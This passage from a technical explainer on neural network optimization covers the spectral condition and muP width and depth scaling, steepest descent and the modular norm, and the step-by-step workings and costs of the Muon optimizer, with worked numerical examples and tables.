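| Matrix with entries of size s | Norm at width 1,024 | Norm at width 4,096 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (initial weights) | 64s | 128s | 2-fold |
| Rank one (update from one example) | 1,024s | 4,096s | 4-fold |

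The condition requires both norms to stay the same, so the entries of the initial weights must halve and those of the update must shrink to a quarter.

This explains Adam's learning rate. With its averages switched off, Adam takes a sign step of size η. The sign of gᵢ·hⱼ is the sign of gᵢ times the sign of hⱼ, so the step for one example still has rank one, and its spectral norm is η√(mn). Setting this equal to √(m/n) gives

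η = 1/n = 1/fan-in

For hidden and output layers the fan-in is the width, so the learning rate must scale as 1/width. The formula also gives a constant rate for input layers, so it reproduces all three Adam entries in the muP table. For SGD, Yang and colleagues get a learning rate proportional to fan-out/fan-in, which reproduces all three SGD entries. A table of word vectors needs a small adjustment because its input is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which has length 1 instead of √n.

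Several earlier optimizers set the Frobenius norm of each step to a fixed fraction of the weights' Frobenius norm. If the initial entries of an n × n weight matrix have size 1/√n, its Frobenius norm is √n, which is 32 at width 1,024 and 64 at width 4,096. A 1% step then has a norm of 0.32 or 0.64. The spectral norm of a rank-one step equals its Frobenius norm, so the step has twice the effect in the wider network. Bernstein had taken part in this earlier work, and the 2023 paper identifies a flawed assumption in a 2020 analysis of which he was the first author, that weights and updates spread their size over directions in the same way. For a square matrix, the fix is to divide the permitted step by √n.

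The common claim that the weights of a very wide network hardly move also depends on the choice of norm. A rank-one step of spectral norm 0.1 changes the same matrix, whose spectral norm is about 2, by 5% in the spectral norm at either width. In the Frobenius norm, the change is 0.3% at width 1,024 and 0.16% at width 4,096. The spectral figure is the better guide to how much the activations change, provided the inputs are aligned with the step.

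### The same rules as muP

The paper's main theorem is that sufficiently wide networks under muP satisfy the spectral condition at any fixed time in training, and that muP is the only stable scaling of its kind for which this is true. The theorem excludes a negligible set of learning rates at which an update could exactly cancel some of the weights. Other scalings can also give activations of the right size. For example, the features still change if only the first layer is trained. But if any norm exceeds the condition, training becomes unstable as the width grows, so the condition describes the largest safe updates for every layer.

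The conventional set-up violates the spectral condition at the output layer. With 4,096 inputs and one output, the condition requires an initial norm of about 1/64, but standard initialization gives about 1. This larger norm does harm once the features align with the output weights. In the experiment on aeroplanes and cars, this alignment was weaker in wider networks at the start of training, but by the end of training under muP it no longer was.

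The elementary derivation shows only that the condition is sufficient, under the assumptions above. The proof of equivalence still uses the Tensor Programs machinery. Its central step is to show that the ratio of an update's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm stays bounded as the width goes to infinity, so each update acts mainly in a limited number of directions. The proof covers optimizers that process the gradient entry by entry, as SGD and Adam do, so it does not cover Muon.

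The condition also fixes only the largest singular value of each step. A step with a single non-zero singular value can satisfy it, and so can a step with 4,096 equal ones. The 2023 paper therefore specifies how large a step should be, but its condition does not determine whether the second kind of step trains a network faster than the first.

### Other optimizers

The condition isn't specific to one optimizer, so one can derive a learning rate for a given optimizer by working out the spectral norm of its step and choosing the rate that makes that norm √(fan-out/fan-in). *Extending μP* (Gupta, Ngom and colleagues, 2026) does this for six optimizers. A 2025 version by Gupta and colleagues covered all of them except Shampoo and Muon.

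Sophia estimates the curvature of the loss and clips every entry of its step to a magnitude of at most 1. Its step is therefore no larger than a sign step, and its learning rate scales as 1/fan-in, like Adam's. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices computed from past gradients. For a rank-one gradient, the norm of the resulting step doesn't depend on the layer's dimensions, so the learning rate has to scale as √(fan-out/fan-in). The original Muon follows the same rule, and a later version with this factor built into the step needs no further scaling.

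Gupta and colleagues trained small GPT and Llama 2 models of several widths and found that the best learning rate did not change with width for the optimizers they plotted. The result for LAMB, a variant of Adam, is puzzling. LAMB makes the Frobenius norm of each step proportional to that of the weights, a rule that Yang and colleagues reject. By their account, LAMB's learning rate should fall like 1/√width. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it needs no scaling, because their derivation treats the Frobenius and spectral norms of the weights as equal, which is wrong for a random matrix. LAMB's rate transferred anyway, which suggests that such tests are not very sensitive. When the width quadruples, an error of this kind shifts the best rate by only a factor of two, and a coarse grid of rates can miss that.

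Other groups' results are mixed. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) confirms that Adam's width rule suits Sophia and Lion, another sign-based optimizer, but reports good transfer only when the learning rate is at or very near its best value. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* found the same best rate for Sophia at widths 256, 512 and 1,024, but tested only three rates. Muon's best rate changed at width 1,024 under what the paper calls naive muP.

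The singular values of a Muon update are all close to one another. If they were exactly equal, a square update matrix would scale the length of every input by the same factor, so the update and input would be perfectly aligned at any batch size. The alignment assumption, which causes the most trouble for AdamW, would then hold automatically.

### Depth

The results so far assume a fixed number of layers. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the condition to networks that grow deeper as well as wider. Modern networks are residual, meaning that each block computes a correction and adds it to a running total. If there are L blocks and training pushes all the corrections in a consistent direction, each can contribute only about 1/L without the total growing with depth. At the start of training, the contributions are random and partly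 cancel, so they could apparently be larger, about 1/√L each.

That is correct if each block contains a single matrix. Suppose a block instead multiplies its input by two matrices and a constant α. Write w₁ and w₂ for the spectral norms of the two matrices, each divided by its own √(fan-out/fan-in), and u₁ and u₂ for the same quantities for their updates. A step changes the block through three products, and to learn as much as possible without blowing up, each should be of order 1/L:

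α·u₂·w₁ ~ 1/L, α·w₂·u₁ ~ 1/L, α·u₂·u₁ ~ 1/L

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives α·w₂·w₁ ~ 1/L, so the initial contribution must also be of order 1/L. Transformer blocks contain several matrices, so this stricter rule applies to them, and blocks with more than two matrices lead to the same scaling. For most modern optimizers, the developer keeps the width rules and multiplies each block's output by a factor proportional to 1/L. SGD also needs a different learning rate, because its steps shrink with the gradient.

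Zheng and colleagues also derived width rules for nine optimizers, including Moonshot's version of Muon. For a square matrix of width n, the spectral norm of that version's step is proportional to η√n, where η is the learning rate, so the learning rate for hidden layers should fall like 1/√n. A model four times as wide would need half the learning rate, compared with a quarter under Adam.

They tested the rules on GPT-2-style models with widths up to 4,096 and depths up to 256, starting from a base model of width 256 and depth 4. After 300 million tokens, the best base learning rate for Moonshot's Muon was nearly the same at all the sizes tested, whereas with the standard set-up it shifted substantially with width. With the looser 1/√L rule, the best rate drifted as depth increased. Adding a third matrix to each block didn't change this pattern. The standard set-up seemed to transfer across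 depth fairly well, but without normalization layers its training became unstable, while the 1/L version still worked at a depth of 256.

The best rate still shifted slightly under the 1/L rule. With Sophia, the standard set-up reached a lower loss after separate tuning. Zheng and colleagues note that their theory concerns stable feature learning in infinitely large linear networks and does not guarantee the lowest loss at any particular size.

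## From one layer to a whole network: the modular norm and steepest descent

The spectral condition limits the size of a layer's step but leaves its direction open. Steepest descent under a norm, an older idea from optimization theory, determines both. It rests on a simple model of what happens to the loss when the weights w change by Δw:

change in loss ≈ gᵀΔw + (λ/2)·‖Δw‖²

The first term multiplies each weight's change by its gradient and adds up the results. This sum would be the exact change in loss if the gradient stayed the same during the step. Because the gradient changes, the second term adds a penalty for curvature. The norm ‖·‖ can be any measure of the size of a step, and the sharpness λ sets how fast the penalty grows.

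### A direction and a step size

Write the step as −c·t, where t has norm 1 and c is the size of the step. The model then gives −c·gᵀt + (λ/2)·c². Whatever the value of c, the best t is the one with the largest gᵀt. The duality map is the function that returns this t, and the dual norm ‖g‖† is the value of gᵀt that it reaches. That leaves −c·‖g‖† + (λ/2)·c², which is lowest at c = ‖g‖†/λ. The best step is therefore

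Δw = −(‖g‖†/λ) · (duality map of g)

and the model predicts that the loss will fall by (‖g‖†)²/(2λ).

If the norm is ordinary length, the duality map is g/‖g‖ and the dual norm is ‖g‖, so the step is −g/λ, which is plain gradient descent with learning rate 1/λ. For the loss ½w² from the first section, λ is 1 and one step reaches the minimum. Other norms give other directions. Many optimizers use only the direction and replace ‖g‖†/λ with a tuned learning rate.

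### Adam and Shampoo without running averages

Bernstein and Newhouse used this result to reinterpret existing optimizers. With its averages switched off, Adam becomes sign descent. If the norm is the largest absolute entry, each entry of t can be anything between −1 and 1, and the best choice is the sign of the corresponding gradient entry. So sign descent is steepest descent under this norm, and the dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries.

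Shampoo multiplies the gradient matrix G by L^(−1/4) on the left and R^(−1/4) on the right, where L and R are sums of GGᵀ and GᵀG over past steps. If L and R include only the current gradient, with singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ, each multiplication divides every non-zero singular value σ of G by √σ. Together they turn each σ into 1, which leaves UVᵀ, the orthogonalized gradient. The duality map of the spectral norm, whose dual norm is the sum of the singular values, also sends G to UVᵀ.

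The matrix from the first section, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), can serve as an example gradient. Its entries are all positive, so the sign step is the all-ones matrix, which has rank one and spectral norm 2. The gradient's singular values are 3 and 1, and setting both to 1 gives the identity matrix. The last two columns of the table show the predicted first-order decrease in the loss when each step is as large as the limit allows.

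| Direction | Rows | Singular values | Fall if the spectral norm is at most 1 | Fall if no entry exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3, 1 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2, 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Spectral descent | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |

Each method is best under its own limit. The sign step acts only on inputs along (1, 1), not on those along (1, −1), although the gradient has a singular value of 1 along (1, −1). Spectral descent acts equally on both directions.

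These equivalences hold only for versions of the optimizers without running averages or sums. In practice, Adam and Shampoo keep them, and Bernstein and Newhouse suggest that the exact role of averaging may still be an open problem. The Shampoo variant that won one of the two tracks of the 2024 AlgoPerf competition for training algorithms also kept its running averages or sums.

### Matching the norm to the layer

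Bernstein and Newhouse argue that the norm should depend on what a layer does. A hidden layer turns one vector with entries of size about 1 into another. The natural measure of such a vector is its root mean square, or RMS, which is its length divided by the square root of its number of entries. The RMS-to-RMS operator norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can increase the RMS of a vector. With n inputs and m outputs, it equals √(n/m)·‖W‖ₒₚ. Setting it to 1 gives ‖W‖ₒₚ = √(m/n), which is the spectral condition again. Its duality map is

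G → √(fan-out/fan-in) · UVᵀ

Every singular value of the step is 2 for a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and ½ for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs. *Sign compression for Muon* (2026) points out that Muon's reference code departs from this rule by keeping the factor at 1 or above.

The simplest argument for this norm concerns a single linear layer with a squared-error loss, the average of ‖y − Wx‖²/(2m) over the examples. When W changes by ΔW, the curvature term is exactly the average of ‖ΔW·x‖²/(2m). If every input has RMS 1, its length is √n, so ‖ΔW·x‖ is at most ‖ΔW‖ₒₚ·√n and the curvature term is at most

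½ · (n/m) · ‖ΔW‖ₒₚ²

This is half the squared RMS-to-RMS norm of the step. The loss therefore has an upper bound with λ = 1 at any width, and a step that minimizes this bound cannot raise the loss.

The bound is tighter for some steps than for others. If ΔW is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, such as the identity, it scales the length of every input by the same factor and the bound is exact. If ΔW has rank one and the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, most inputs are nearly perpendicular to the one direction ΔW acts on. The bound then overstates the curvature by a factor of n, or 4,096 at that width, so a low-rank step can be much safer than this model implies.

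Carlson and colleagues used the same method in 2015. They bounded the loss by a quadratic in the spectral norm, then minimized the bound. Their update, spectral descent, is −(s/λ)·UVᵀ, where s is the sum of the gradient's singular values. For the example above, it is −4/λ times the identity. They first applied it to restricted Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network, and then to deep networks. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, report that it substantially sped up the training of small networks in clock time. Computing U and V exactly is slow, so Carlson and colleagues approximated them with a randomized method called sketching. Sketching is most accurate for the largest singular values, but much of the benefit of UVᵀ may come from the small ones. Muon instead uses Newton-Schulz iteration, which acts on all the singular values.

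Word vectors need a different norm. The embedding table is a matrix with one column per token, and its input is a vector with a single 1, so the output is always one column. Suppose a step moves 10,000 columns by the same vector. The step's spectral norm is √10,000 = 100 times the length of that vector, because the spectral norm allows for inputs that combine all 10,000 tokens. The network never receives such an input, so a limit on the spectral norm would make the step 100 times smaller than necessary. The appropriate norm is the largest RMS of any column, and its duality map rescales each column of the gradient to RMS 1. The vector for a rare word whose gradient column has RMS 0.001 then moves as far as the vector for a common word whose gradient column has RMS 0.1.

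### One norm for all the weights

An optimizer has to divide a network's total change between its layers. Carlson and colleagues derived their step for one layer at a time and used a heuristic to extend it to all layers. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead builds a norm for the whole network from the norms of its parts, called modules.

Every module has a norm for its weights, a sensitivity μ and a mass M. The sensitivity is an upper limit on how much the module can magnify a change in its input. The mass sets the module's share of the learning. The norm must be chosen so that a weight change of norm 0.1 alters the output by at most 0.1, to first order. For a linear layer, the RMS-to-RMS norm has this property as long as the inputs have an RMS of at most 1. If the norm of the weights is also at most 1, the layer's sensitivity is 1.

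When module 1 feeds into module 2, the masses add up to M = M₁ + M₂ and the sensitivities multiply. The norm of the combined step is

max( μ₂·(M/M₁)·‖Δw₁‖ , (M/M₂)·‖Δw₂‖ )

The first term contains μ₂ because a change in module 1's output still has to pass through module 2.

For example, let modules 1 and 2 have masses 1 and 3, and let module 2 have a sensitivity of 2. Then M = 4 and the norm is the larger of 8·‖Δw₁‖ and 1.33·‖Δw₂‖. With a total norm of 0.1, module 1 can take a step of norm up to 0.0125 and module 2 a step of norm up to 0.075. Module 2 can double the effect of module 1's step, so the two steps contribute at most 0.025 and 0.075 to the change in the final output, the same 1:3 ratio as the masses.

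Applying the rule repeatedly gives a norm for any chain of layers, and the norm is the same however the layers are grouped. For modules that run side by side on the same input, the sensitivities add and the norm does not include μ₂. The modular norm of a whole network is therefore the largest of its layers' norms after each is multiplied by a constant that depends on the architecture and the masses.

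Because the norm takes the maximum over layers, once one layer uses its full allowance, the others can use theirs without increasing the overall norm, so every layer moves at every step. In 2017, Flynn proposed a similar construction with a weighted sum of the layers' norms. Under a sum, the best step uses the whole allowance on the layer that reduces the loss most per unit, and leaves the other layers unchanged. Flynn's method also needed a heuristic to update all the layers at once.

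### Learning rates across width and depth

Large and colleagues proved that, to first order, each module's share of the total mass limits its contribution to the change in the output. They also derived formulas for how curvature builds up as modules are combined. For a residual network with L blocks, they multiply each block's output by 1/L and the running total by (L − 1)/L. Three constants, α, β and γ, describe a block's curvature with respect to its weights, to its weights and inputs jointly, and to its inputs, respectively. The sharpness of the whole stack is at most α + β + γ/3, however many blocks there are. Zheng and colleagues later derived the same 1/L factor for blocks with several matrices.

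In the experiments, Large and colleagues took the update from ordinary Adam or SGD, divided each layer's part by its norm and the constants above, and multiplied the result by one learning rate. They trained small GPT models for 10,000 steps on about 164 million tokens of web text, varying the width with the number of blocks fixed at three, and the number of blocks with the width fixed at 128. They also trained two types of residual network on CIFAR-10 images. The best learning rate stayed roughly the same across widths and depths. Normalized SGD came close to Adam in many cases and needed less memory.

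Normalization made less difference to transfer across depth. Plain Adam already transferred better in their version of GPT than in a standard one, because they had also changed the initial weights and several scaling factors. No run used weight decay, so the experiments do not test Kosson and colleagues' argument that weight decay produces much of the transfer in practice.

The masses are another setting to tune. Large and colleagues gave the input and output layers a mass of 1 each and all the hidden layers together a mass of m. The best m was 0.5 for one of the image networks, at every depth, and roughly 5 to 10 for a small GPT. When they let m grow with the number of blocks, the input and output layers learned too little and transfer across depth failed. The best m carried over from a small GPT to a larger one, so a developer can tune it on the smaller model. In a test on a small network,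 estimating the spectral norms made training take 23% longer, 124 seconds instead of 101.

### muP and Shampoo as parts of one duality map

Dividing an update by its norm sets its size but leaves the ratios between its singular values unchanged. In the 2 × 2 example, the normalized gradient has singular values of 1 and ⅓, and the duality map sets both to 1. Bernstein and Newhouse see the earlier paper's reliance on normalization alone as a shortcoming. *Modular Duality* replaces normalization with the duality map of the modular norm, a procedure they call modular dualization. It applies each layer's own duality map to that layer's gradient, then scales the results by the masses and sensitivities. In the two-module example, a learning rate of 0.1 again gives steps of norm 0.0125 and 0.075, but if the modules are linear layers, each step is now a multiple of UVᵀ.

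They motivate this with an argument about types of quantity. A gradient measures loss per unit of weight, so subtracting it from a weight is like subtracting a price per metre from a length. For the loss ½w², measuring w in units 100 times smaller makes its numerical value 100 times larger and its gradient 100 times smaller, so the best learning rate becomes 10,000 times larger. A duality map converts the gradient into a step measured in the units of the weights.

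The duality map for a linear layer is √(fan-out/fan-in)·UVᵀ. The factor √(fan-out/fan-in) is the update size that the spectral condition prescribes, which leads to muP. The matrix UVᵀ is the step Shampoo takes when it keeps no memory of past gradients. Bernstein and Newhouse therefore describe muP and Shampoo as partial approximations to a single duality map. Adam under muP takes steps of the right size at every width, but computes their direction entry by entry. Shampoo has the spectral direction, but its learning rate has to supply the missing factor.

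This joins a method for scaling up training with a method for speeding it up. Choosing the RMS-to-RMS norm amounts to assuming the spectral condition, so the agreement with muP is not independent evidence for the duality map. Only the claim that all the singular values of a step should be equal goes beyond muP, and that claim depends on the curvature model being good.

The new direction also changes how far the weights move. In the earlier example of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a Frobenius norm of 64, a rank-one step of spectral norm 0.1 changed the weights by 0.16% in the Frobenius norm. An orthogonalized step of the same spectral norm has a Frobenius norm of 0.1·√4,096 = 6.4, so it changes the weights by 10%.

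### How well the model fits real curvature

Large and colleagues proved that the loss of any network built from suitable modules obeys an upper bound of the required form. In principle, this bound supplies a λ and therefore a step size, but λ can be far too large. For the usual loss of a language model, their formula includes the curvature of the loss with respect to the output scores. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this part can be as large as 25,000, which happens when the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens. It is about 224 if the scores are random with typical size 1, and about 1 if the changes in the scores avoid the most curved directions. Large and colleagues call the assumption behind the last figure "dubious" and say the one behind 224 may be too. Depending on which figure is used, the recommended step sizes differ by a factor of up to 25,000.

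Multiplying worst-case bounds across many layers adds to the problem. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) used products of norms to compute a curvature bound for part of a pretrained model. The bound was 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature found by sampling, though sampling can miss the true maximum, so the true gap may be smaller. This bound is not the modular norm's, but it multiplies norms in a similar way.

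The bound may also depend on width. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) derives one that grows like √width for the RMS-to-RMS norm. This factor can arise at the nonlinear functions, where the curvature depends on the squares of the changes in the activations. For a change of RMS 1 across n entries, the squares also have RMS 1 if the change is spread evenly, but they have RMS √n if it is concentrated in a single entry of size √n. With this factor, increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 would multiply λ by 4. Large and colleagues found no comparable shift in the best learning rate, which suggests that real activations rarely come near this worst case.

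An optimizer could avoid these bounds by measuring λ during training. However, the curvature responds to the learning rate. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, studied descent under several norms, including the largest spectral norm over all layers. From the definitions, one step changes the loss by exactly

−η · (1 − η·D/2) · (‖g‖†)²

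where η is the learning rate and D is the average curvature along the step, measured in the chosen norm. The loss falls only if D is below 2/η. In their runs, both D and an estimate of the highest curvature in any direction rose until they were near 2/η, or slightly above it, and then stayed there. The ordinary Euclidean measure of curvature remained far below that level in spectral descent, so the spectral norm does identify where instability sets in.

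It does not supply a fixed λ. In one run with η = 0.002, the threshold was 1,000, and halving η would double it. Islamov and colleagues also replaced the true loss with its quadratic approximation at four points in that run. The two losses stayed close until the curvature reached the threshold. After that, in the phase where real training settles, the approximation quickly diverged while real training continued. These runs used the full dataset for every gradient and no momentum, unlike language model training. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) also shows that under non-Euclidean norms the threshold can differ between directions, so the same learning rate can lead to convergence from some starting points and divergence from others.

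Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Gluon*. They trained a 124-million-weight language model with a version of Scion, a relative of Muon that takes spectral steps in the transformer blocks and sign steps in the embedding table. To estimate each layer's curvature, they divided the change in the gradient between two steps by the size of the step. The curvature was nearly proportional to the gradient's dual norm, so a fixed λ described it poorly. The fitted constant of proportionality was about 70 for the blocks and 1.3 for the embeddings, for which their theory gives step sizes of 0.014 and 0.77. The best values from tuning were 0.018 and 1.08.

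The measurements behind this apparently successful prediction came from a run that already used the tuned step sizes. Gradients from different batches are noisy. If two successive gradients were unrelated and equally large, their difference would be about √2 times as large as either. Dividing by a step of 0.018 would then give a constant of about 79 and a recommended step of 0.013, whatever the true curvature. The same calculation gives a step of 0.76 for the embeddings. Both steps are very close to the published predictions, so the method may largely be reproducing the step size used in the run.

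Riabinin and colleagues also trained an image network with full-dataset gradients, which have no such noise. The fitted constants were about 3 for most layers and 0.03 for the final layer, consistent with the final layer's much larger tuned step size. But Islamov and colleagues found that when the step size doesn't depend on the gradient, the curvature settles near 2·‖g‖†/η. That would also make the fitted constant inversely proportional to the step size in use. A stronger test would be to measure the curvature in a run with a badly chosen step size and check whether the formula recovers the good one.

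The curvature model also doesn't settle which norm to use, because λ depends on the norm. In the 2 × 2 example, the dual norms of the gradient are √10 for the Frobenius norm, 4 for the spectral norm and 6 for the largest entry. Squaring them and dividing by 2λ gives predicted falls of 5/λ, 8/λ and 18/λ, so sign descent would have by far the largest predicted fall if λ were the same for all three. But *Which Geometry on Which Layer?* (2026) shows that for an m × n matrix, λ under the spectral norm can be as large as the Frobenius λ times the smaller dimension, and λ under the largest-entry norm can be as large as the Frobenius λ times m·n. In this example those factors are 2 and 4, so in the worst case the predicted falls become 5, 4 and 4.5 divided by the Frobenius λ, and plain gradient descent has the largest.

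Where a real network falls between these extremes depends on its activations. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) derives curvature bounds in which a layer's spectral λ is larger than its Frobenius λ by a factor of the stable rank of the incoming activations. The spectral norm therefore adds little to the curvature penalty when the activations lie mostly along a few directions, but if they spread over thousands, the extra penalty can outweigh the gain from the larger dual norm.

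## How the Muon optimizer works

Muon is spectral descent with momentum, except that it approximates UVᵀ to save compute. The name stands for "momentum orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz". Keller Jordan, Yuchen Jin and colleagues, including Bernstein and Newhouse, introduced it in a 2024 blog post, *Muon: An optimizer for hidden layers in neural networks*.

The first evidence for Muon came from speed contests. In one, contestants train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, and Muon cut the record from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an A100 chip. In another, the NanoGPT speedrun, they train a small GPT-2-type model to a loss of 3.28 on web text. Muon improved that record by a factor of 1.35 in October 2024. Jordan and colleagues also used Muon to train a 1.5-billion-weight model to the level of GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag in 10 hours on eight H100 chips, compared with 13.3 hours for AdamW.

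Jordan and colleagues preferred contests because papers often compare new optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW. In a contest, the baseline is the previous record, which other people have already tried to beat. An AdamW step takes less time than a Muon step, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much per step could have taken the record back. Instead, seven different researchers set twelve further NanoGPT records by the time of the post, all with Muon. This is good evidence for small models, but Jordan and colleagues listed training with more than 20 billion weights and a trillion tokens as an open question.

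### One step in order

For each hidden weight matrix W with gradient G, Muon stores one running matrix B, which starts at zero. The software library PyTorch now includes the algorithm, and PyTorch's *Muon* page sets out the calculation. With the default settings, one step goes as follows:

1. Add the new gradient to the momentum: B ← 0.95·B + G
2. Look ahead: M = G + 0.95·B
3. Divide by the Frobenius norm: X = M/‖M‖, where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm
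4. Repeat five times: X ← 3.4445·X − 4.7750·(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315·(XXᵀ)²X
5. Rescale for the shape of the matrix: X ← s·X
6. Apply weight decay: W ← (1 − η·λ)·W
7. Update the weights: W ← W − η·X

B is a sum of gradients instead of an average, so a steady gradient makes it grow to 20 times that gradient. This doesn't affect the step, because line 3 removes the overall scale.

Line 2 is a form of Nesterov momentum. B already contains the newest gradient once, so M contains it 1.95 times. If all gradients are equally large, the newest one makes up 9.75% of M, compared with 5% of B. Jordan and colleagues found that this form of momentum worked a little better than ordinary momentum in every case they tried.

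In 2022, Tuddenham and colleagues orthogonalized each gradient and then applied momentum. Jordan and colleagues report better results when momentum comes first, as it does in Muon. A likely reason is that orthogonalization makes all directions equally large, including those that contain only noise from the current batch, so it helps if momentum averages out some of that noise beforehand.

AdamW stores two running averages for every weight, while Muon stores only one value per weight, in B. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), the report on Moonshot's first large Muon runs, therefore puts Muon's extra memory at half of AdamW's.

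### Newton-Schulz iteration

Newton-Schulz iteration avoids calculating U and V exactly, which is slow. It needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do quickly, and Jordan and colleagues found that it stays stable in 16-bit arithmetic.

To see why it works, write X = UΣVᵀ. Because UᵀU and VᵀV are identity matrices, the products simplify:

(XXᵀ)X = UΣ³Vᵀ and (XXᵀ)²X = UΣ⁵Vᵀ

Line 4 therefore leaves U and V alone and replaces each singular value x by

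p(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

The singular values have to start between 0 and 1. A value of 1.5 would go to 4.5 and then diverge. Dividing the matrix by its Frobenius norm prevents this, because that norm is never smaller than the largest singular value.

A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.340, then 0.992, then 0.707. It nearly reaches 1 and then falls because p(1) is only 0.701. The table follows three starting values through all five iterations. The last column shows their final values under a simpler polynomial, 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵, which Jordan and colleagues give as a baseline.

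| Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | Simpler polynomial, after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.340 | 0.992 | 0.707 | 1.107 | 0.712 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.118 | 0.400 | 1.093 | 0.699 | 0.312 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.140 | 0.471 | 0.032 |

The simpler polynomial converges to exactly 1, but it only doubles a small value at each iteration, while Muon's polynomial multiplies it by 3.44. Jordan and colleagues found the coefficients by a numerical search that aimed to make the first coefficient as large as possible while keeping the final values between 0.7 and 1.3.

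With these coefficients, five iterations bring every singular value that starts above about 0.0015 to between 0.68 and 1.20. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the root mean square of the singular values after line 3 is 1/64, or about 0.016, so five iterations are enough for every singular value at least a tenth that size. Much smaller ones stay small, so the result is only approximately orthogonal.

### Why values near one suffice

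Jordan and colleagues noticed that updates from momentum SGD and Adam are usually close to low rank, with a few directions dominating. They speculate that orthogonalization helps by enlarging "rare directions" that are small in the update but still important for learning.

Suppose a 1024 × 1024 momentum matrix has one singular value of 1 and 1,023 of 0.01. After the division and five iterations, the large one is 0.753 and the small ones are 0.684, so the ratio between them has fallen from 100 to 1.1.

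The first-order model of steepest descent leads to a similar conclusion. If the gradient equals this momentum matrix and all steps have the same spectral norm, the approximate step achieves 92% of the fall in loss predicted for the exact UVᵀ, while a step along the gradient achieves 10%. If all the singular values start above 0.0015, the approximate step achieves at least 0.68/1.20, or 57%, of the predicted fall.

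In practice, Jordan and colleagues found that errors of up to about 0.3 in the singular values did not harm the loss. Liu and colleagues found that ten iterations gave a result closer to orthogonal than five did, but training did not improve. However, extra iterations with this polynomial only raise the remaining small singular values. The others keep varying between 0.68 and 1.20, so the test doesn't show how exact orthogonalization would affect training.

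The NanoGPT contestants later switched to Polar Express, a more accurate method for the same calculation. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, this was one of several changes made in those three months. Greater accuracy may therefore help a little when it takes no extra time, but Muon was already setting records without Polar Express.

### The cost of the extra arithmetic

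For an n × m matrix whose smaller side is m, each iteration involves three matrix multiplications. Computing XXᵀ takes 2nm² operations, squaring the result takes 2m³, and multiplying by X takes another 2nm². (If the matrix has more rows than columns, the code transposes it first.) The total is at most 6nm². Ordinary training on a batch of b tokens takes about 6nmb operations for the same matrix, so five iterations add at most

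5 · 6nm² / (6nmb) = 5m/b

Meta's Llama 3 405B has a width of 16,384 and a batch size of about 16 million tokens, so Muon's overhead would be 5 · 16,384/16,000,000, or about 0.5%.

A large batch lowers the relative overhead because Muon orthogonalizes once per step, however many tokens the step uses. At the same width, a batch of half a million tokens would raise the overhead to 16%. In a mixture-of-experts model, b counts only the tokens that reach a particular expert. If an expert receives one token in 32, the overhead for its matrices is 32 times the figure calculated from the full batch.

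The formula also assumes that no two chips do the same work. Large models are split across many chips, and while AdamW can update each piece of a matrix separately, Muon needs the whole matrix at once. *Dion* (2025) argues that the 0.5% figure was unrealistic because Moonshot's distributed version of Muon had to repeat some of the computation. Later work such as *Gram Newton-Schulz* redesigned the iteration to run faster on current chips.

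### Which weights stay with AdamW

Muon updates only the matrices in the hidden layers. AdamW updates the network's biases and normalization parameters, which are vectors. A vector treated as a matrix has only one singular value, so orthogonalization has nothing to equalize and would only set the vector's length to 1.

AdamW also updates the table of word vectors. Theory gives a reason to treat this table differently, because the spectral norm is the wrong measure for it, as the previous section explained. However, following the duality map would mean rescaling the table's columns instead of using AdamW.

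The output layer also stays with AdamW, although it multiplies ordinary activation vectors as a hidden layer does. Jordan and colleagues found that transformers trained better with AdamW in this layer and wrote that the choice did not seem to follow from the theory. They also got better results by separately orthogonalizing the three matrices that produce the queries, keys and values for attention, which many programs store as one matrix. Each then gets a full-sized step even if the gradients of the other two are much larger.

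These exceptions are easy to miss in code. The example on the PyTorch page gives Muon every two-dimensional parameter, which in a language model would include the word vectors and the output layer. But the same page says to train word vectors with a standard method such as AdamW.

### Three scale factors

After Newton-Schulz iteration, the step has a spectral norm of roughly 1 whatever the shape of the matrix. The factor s in line 5 then scales the step according to that shape. PyTorch offers three versions of s, from Jordan's original code, Bernstein's blog post *Deriving Muon*, and Moonshot. The table compares them for matrices given as fan-out × fan-in.

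| Version | Factor s | 4096 × 1024 | 1024 × 4096 | 8192 × 2048 | 2048 × 8192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | √max(1, fan-out/fan-in) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bernstein | √(fan-out/fan-in) | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Moonshot | 0.2·√max(fan-out, fan-in) | 12.8 | 12.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |

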